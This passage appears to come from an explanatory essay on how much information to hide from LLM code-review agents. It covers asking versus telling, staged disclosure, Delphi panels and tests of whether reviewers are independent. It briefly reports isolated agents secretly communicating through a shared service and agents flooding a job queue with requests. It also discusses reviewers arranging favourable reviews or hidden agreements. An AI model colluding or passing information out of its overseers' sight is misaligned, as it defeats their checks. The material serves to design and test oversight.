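Not all newer models do better. In Anthropic's version, groups of four Claude agents chose between two options. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, but groups running the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time. Those groups did worse than guessing because the facts that every agent knew pointed to the wrong option, and discussion often failed to overturn that first impression.

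### Asking, telling and trying

Whether agents can ask for the information they lack also matters. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, had two agents sort objects into four bins on a table. Each agent had only some of the sorting rules, such as "the bear and the ball go in the same bin", and could reach only its own side of the table and the middle. The researchers trained small models to play under four communication rules and tested them on 300 new games.

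They also added a verifier, a program that checks each move an agent proposes and rejects those that break the rules of the game, repeat earlier messages or conflict with what the agent could already work out. The table gives the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B when it wrote out its reasoning.

| What both agents may do | Without the verifier | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and tell | 58.7% | 89.3% |
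| Ask, and tell only when asked | 56.7% | 82.7% |
| Tell, but not ask | 37.0% | 65.3% |
| Neither | 38.3% | 54.3% |

Asking worked better than telling, probably because an agent knows which facts it lacks but has to guess which ones its partner lacks. When agents could only tell and had no verifier, 79% of the facts they shared were redundant. Pairs whose agents followed different communication rules also did badly. When one agent could only tell and the other could tell only when asked, the pair succeeded in 41.0% of games even with the verifier, because the first agent couldn't ask the second for its facts.

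The verifier helped under every rule, although it gave neither agent the other's facts. Much of the failure evidently came from agents making poor use of the information they already had.

The same model succeeded in 84.7% of games, or 94.3% with the verifier, when it played without messages or written reasoning. This complicates the case for communication, but the model succeeded largely by trying placements until they worked. In games with human partners, the silent agent made 3.64 rejected placements per game, compared with 1.92 for the agent that could ask for and share information, and people found the silent agent more confusing.

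A team can use trial and error deliberately if mistakes do little harm. The shop could run all its components together in a test copy, slow down the refund component and count the refunds. This would expose the fault even if no reviewer had read both components, but somebody would have to think of testing slow replies.

### False alarms, duplicated work and unnoticed patterns

A reviewer that lacks the requirements may object to something the customer wanted. If the customer asked for refunds to exclude postage, a reviewer that sees only the code may report the missing postage as a fault, and the writer may then wrongly add it. Song's experiments with withheld requests did not establish how common this is.

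Separated agents also repeat one another's work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. They shared the code and claimed tasks by leaving files in a folder, but had no other way to communicate. This worked while there were many separate failing tests to work on. When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

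Carlini solved this without adding any messages. He used an established compiler for most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, so each agent met different bugs in the rest. He still had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together, which is the kind of fault the shop's reviewers missed.

Agents that share information don't always find much more per token than agents that work independently. Anthropic compared agents that searched assigned parts of 15 software projects independently with 45 agents that shared a forum and chose where to look. The independent agents found 21 security flaws and the sharing agents found 266, but the sharing agents used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. In the parts that both groups searched, Anthropic judged the number of flaws found per token to be comparable. It also called the methods complementary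 because only 12 flaws appeared in both lists. That seems to overstate the independent agents' contribution, since they found only nine flaws that the sharing agents missed.

Laboratories let agents share a lot of information when the agents build something together. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent ran in its own sandbox without internet access, but all could use a shared code repository and a database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions.

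An earlier team of dozens of agents had taken 11 days and used three times as many output tokens. The comparison can't show how much the database helped, because the later team also had a newer model and 47 results from the first proof. But Martin and colleagues report that the earlier project's first attempts failed when agents lost track of the project's state, and that a platform with a shared map of the work solved the problem. On that platform, agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that these checks caught several false statements early.

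Sharing does little harm in such a project because Lean, the proof-checking language, tests every step, so the operator doesn't have to treat the agents' agreement as evidence that a proof is valid. A code-review team often has to rely on agreement, so the shop has good reason to let its writers share notes but keep those notes from its reviewers.

Isolation can also mean that nobody sees enough cases to notice a pattern. The refund component might have become slow because 30 changes each added half a second to its reply. A reviewer that saw only one of them would reasonably approve it. Anthropic observed a related problem when agents shared a job queue but had no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that contacted the queue 30 times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. The shop could ask one agent to look for trends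 in the finished records of many changes. If that agent has no vote, what it learns from old cases can't directly affect the verdict on a new one.

### Revealing information in stages

An operator can hide information at first and reveal it later. In *staged disclosure*, a reviewer gives a first verdict with little context, receives more information step by step, and records each change of mind with a reason. The operator saves each verdict where the reviewer can't edit it. Reviewer A's record might look like this:

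| Newly revealed | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The button's code | Approve | Resending after ten seconds is a sensible precaution |
| The customer's request | Approve | The button does what the request asks |
| Facts about the other components | Reject | One press can pay twice |
| The other reviewers' verdicts | Reject | They contain no new evidence |

The record shows what caused each change. If reviewer A had gone back to approving at the last step, the shop would have had a clear sign of conformity.

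Forensic scientists use a similar method called *linear sequential unmasking*. An examiner who has already seen a suspect's print may start finding its features in a blurred print from the crime scene, so the linear approach requires the examiner to study the crime-scene print first. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory later put more emphasis on a linear approach, partly because government inspectors had found circular reasoning in the case.

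*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that covers other kinds of evidence. Experts see only information relevant to their task, starting with what is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

There is good evidence for the problem this method addresses. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review by Cooper and Meterko that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. These studies show that context changes judgments, but not that a better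 order makes them more accurate.

Critics reply that context can make a decision more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports that Thompson tested this argument with a mathematical model and found that irrelevant information can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person if it makes examiners more willing to declare a match. Context can also cause evidence to be counted twice, as when a reviewer approves a change because its tests passed and a combiner then counts both the approval and the test results.

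The *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, applies staged disclosure to groups. Experts first give estimates and reasons independently. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates, often over several rounds. *Forecasting* (2020) cites Rowe and Wright's conclusion that Delphi groups can forecast more accurately than groups using unstructured methods. Anonymity keeps dominant personalities from controlling the result, but the extra rounds take time and some experts drop out. Experts can still follow the majority in the summary, as agents do in debate, so an operator should keep the first-round estimates.

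### Few tests with language models

Few experiments have tried staged disclosure with language models. The two closest experiments do not establish whether a reviewer that commits to an early verdict and then learns more ends up more accurate than one that sees everything at once.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, ran Delphi panels of five copies of a model, each with a different expert role. Panels of GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 predicted how well AI agents had done on three cybersecurity tests, and their estimates correlated with the true results at 0.91 to 0.98. But these panels worked for only one round, so they did not test the effect of exchanging and revising estimates. Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they compared their panels with human experts on questions without known answers. There, the written reasons helped the researchers trace one disagreement to an ambiguous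 question.

The same study shows how much hiding names can harm a panel's judgement. On one test, the correlation was −0.22 when the panel saw only scores, without the names of the agents or the test, and 0.97 when it knew what the agents and the test were. Most of the gain came from the agents' names. The panel couldn't inspect the agents' work, so the names were its best evidence. A code reviewer, who can read the code, has less need to know who wrote it.

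Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested a procedure that records evidence before a verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 compared 1,500 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. In one condition, the model listed criteria and evidence, then gave its verdict while it could still see the answers. In another, it listed the evidence without choosing a winner, and a second call to the model decided from that list alone. Agreement with the human choices fell from 76.0% in the first condition to 71.7% in the second for Claude, and from 75.6% to 70.0% for GPT-5. Deciding from the list alone also made verdicts depend more on which answer came first.

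Singh admits that the procedure changed several things at once, including the number of calls. Still, the most likely explanation is that the lists left out details the second call needed. An operator who saves a first verdict should therefore keep the original work available at every later stage. The shop's fresh reviewer should be able to open both components, not just the lists of facts about them.

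Staged disclosure may have another weakness when the reviewer is a language model. The reviewer's first verdict stays in its context, and Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own earlier work too leniently. The shop could give the saved reasons and the new information to a fresh copy of the model, without saying who wrote the reasons, and compare its verdict with the original reviewer's.

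### Choosing what to hide

Most of the items below need to stay hidden only for a while, or only from some agents.

| What to hide | From whom | Failure this addresses | Cost | How to restore the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The writer's conversation | Reviewers | Accepting the writer's account | Objections to deliberate choices | Reveal it after the first verdict |
| The customer's request | Some reviewers | Checking only what the request mentions | False alarms and missed requirements | Reveal it after the first verdict |
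| Other verdicts | Reviewers | Conformity | One reviewer's discovery doesn't reach the others | Share facts and test results first, verdicts last |
| Other components | Reviewers | Overlong contexts and shared misleading documents | Faults between components | Exchange facts, then test the whole system |
| Names and roles | Reviewers and combiner | Favouritism and deference | Loss of evidence about reliability | Give the combiner measured accuracy |
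| Earlier cases | Reviewers | Returned favours and imitation | Unnoticed patterns | Give the records to an agent without a vote |
| Notes and shared storage | Reviewers | Hidden agreements | Duplicated work | Assign different checks in advance |
| Which verdicts the operator will recheck | Writer and reviewers | Careless or invented work | The expense of rechecking | Report faults after the recheck |

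Assigning reviewers at random complements these measures, because an agent that doesn't know who will review its work has less chance to arrange a favourable review.

### Testing whether reviewers are independent

An operator can plant known errors and count how often reviewers miss the same ones. Suppose the shop plants 200 faults. Reviewer A misses 40 of them and reviewer B misses 50. If their misses were independent, both would miss about

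200 × (40/200) × (50/200) = 10 faults.

If both in fact miss 30, the correlation between their errors is

(0.15 − 0.20 × 0.25) / √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.58.

If every pair of the three reviewers has a correlation of about 0.58, the panel has 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.58), or about 1.4, effective votes. The sample has to be fairly large, because with only 20 planted faults the shop would expect one joint miss and would learn very little from seeing two.

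The planted faults should include missing requirements and faults that involve two components, since isolation is most likely to hide these. To measure false alarms, the shop should also include sound changes that look strange to a reviewer who hasn't seen the request. People can plant only the faults they think of, and the reviewers may share their blind spots, so it is useful to add faults that customers found after release.

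Copies of a model make similar mistakes even without communicating, so a high correlation doesn't prove that reviewers are sharing information. To separate the two causes, the shop can run some pairs of reviewers at the same time on its normal system and others on completely separate systems. If the correlation is 0.58 in both cases, shared weaknesses probably explain it. If it falls to 0.40 on separate systems, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, information is probably passing between reviewers on the normal system.

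The shop should also search for shared writable state, since METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through a service they all used. It can place a harmless, unique phrase in one reviewer's environment and then search for it from another reviewer's environment, including in download histories, logs, test databases and lists of file names. It should repeat the search after a restart and try to write to every service that is supposed to be read-only. The search can miss shared state in places nobody thought to check, so the shop needs to repeat it whenever it gives the reviewers a new tool.
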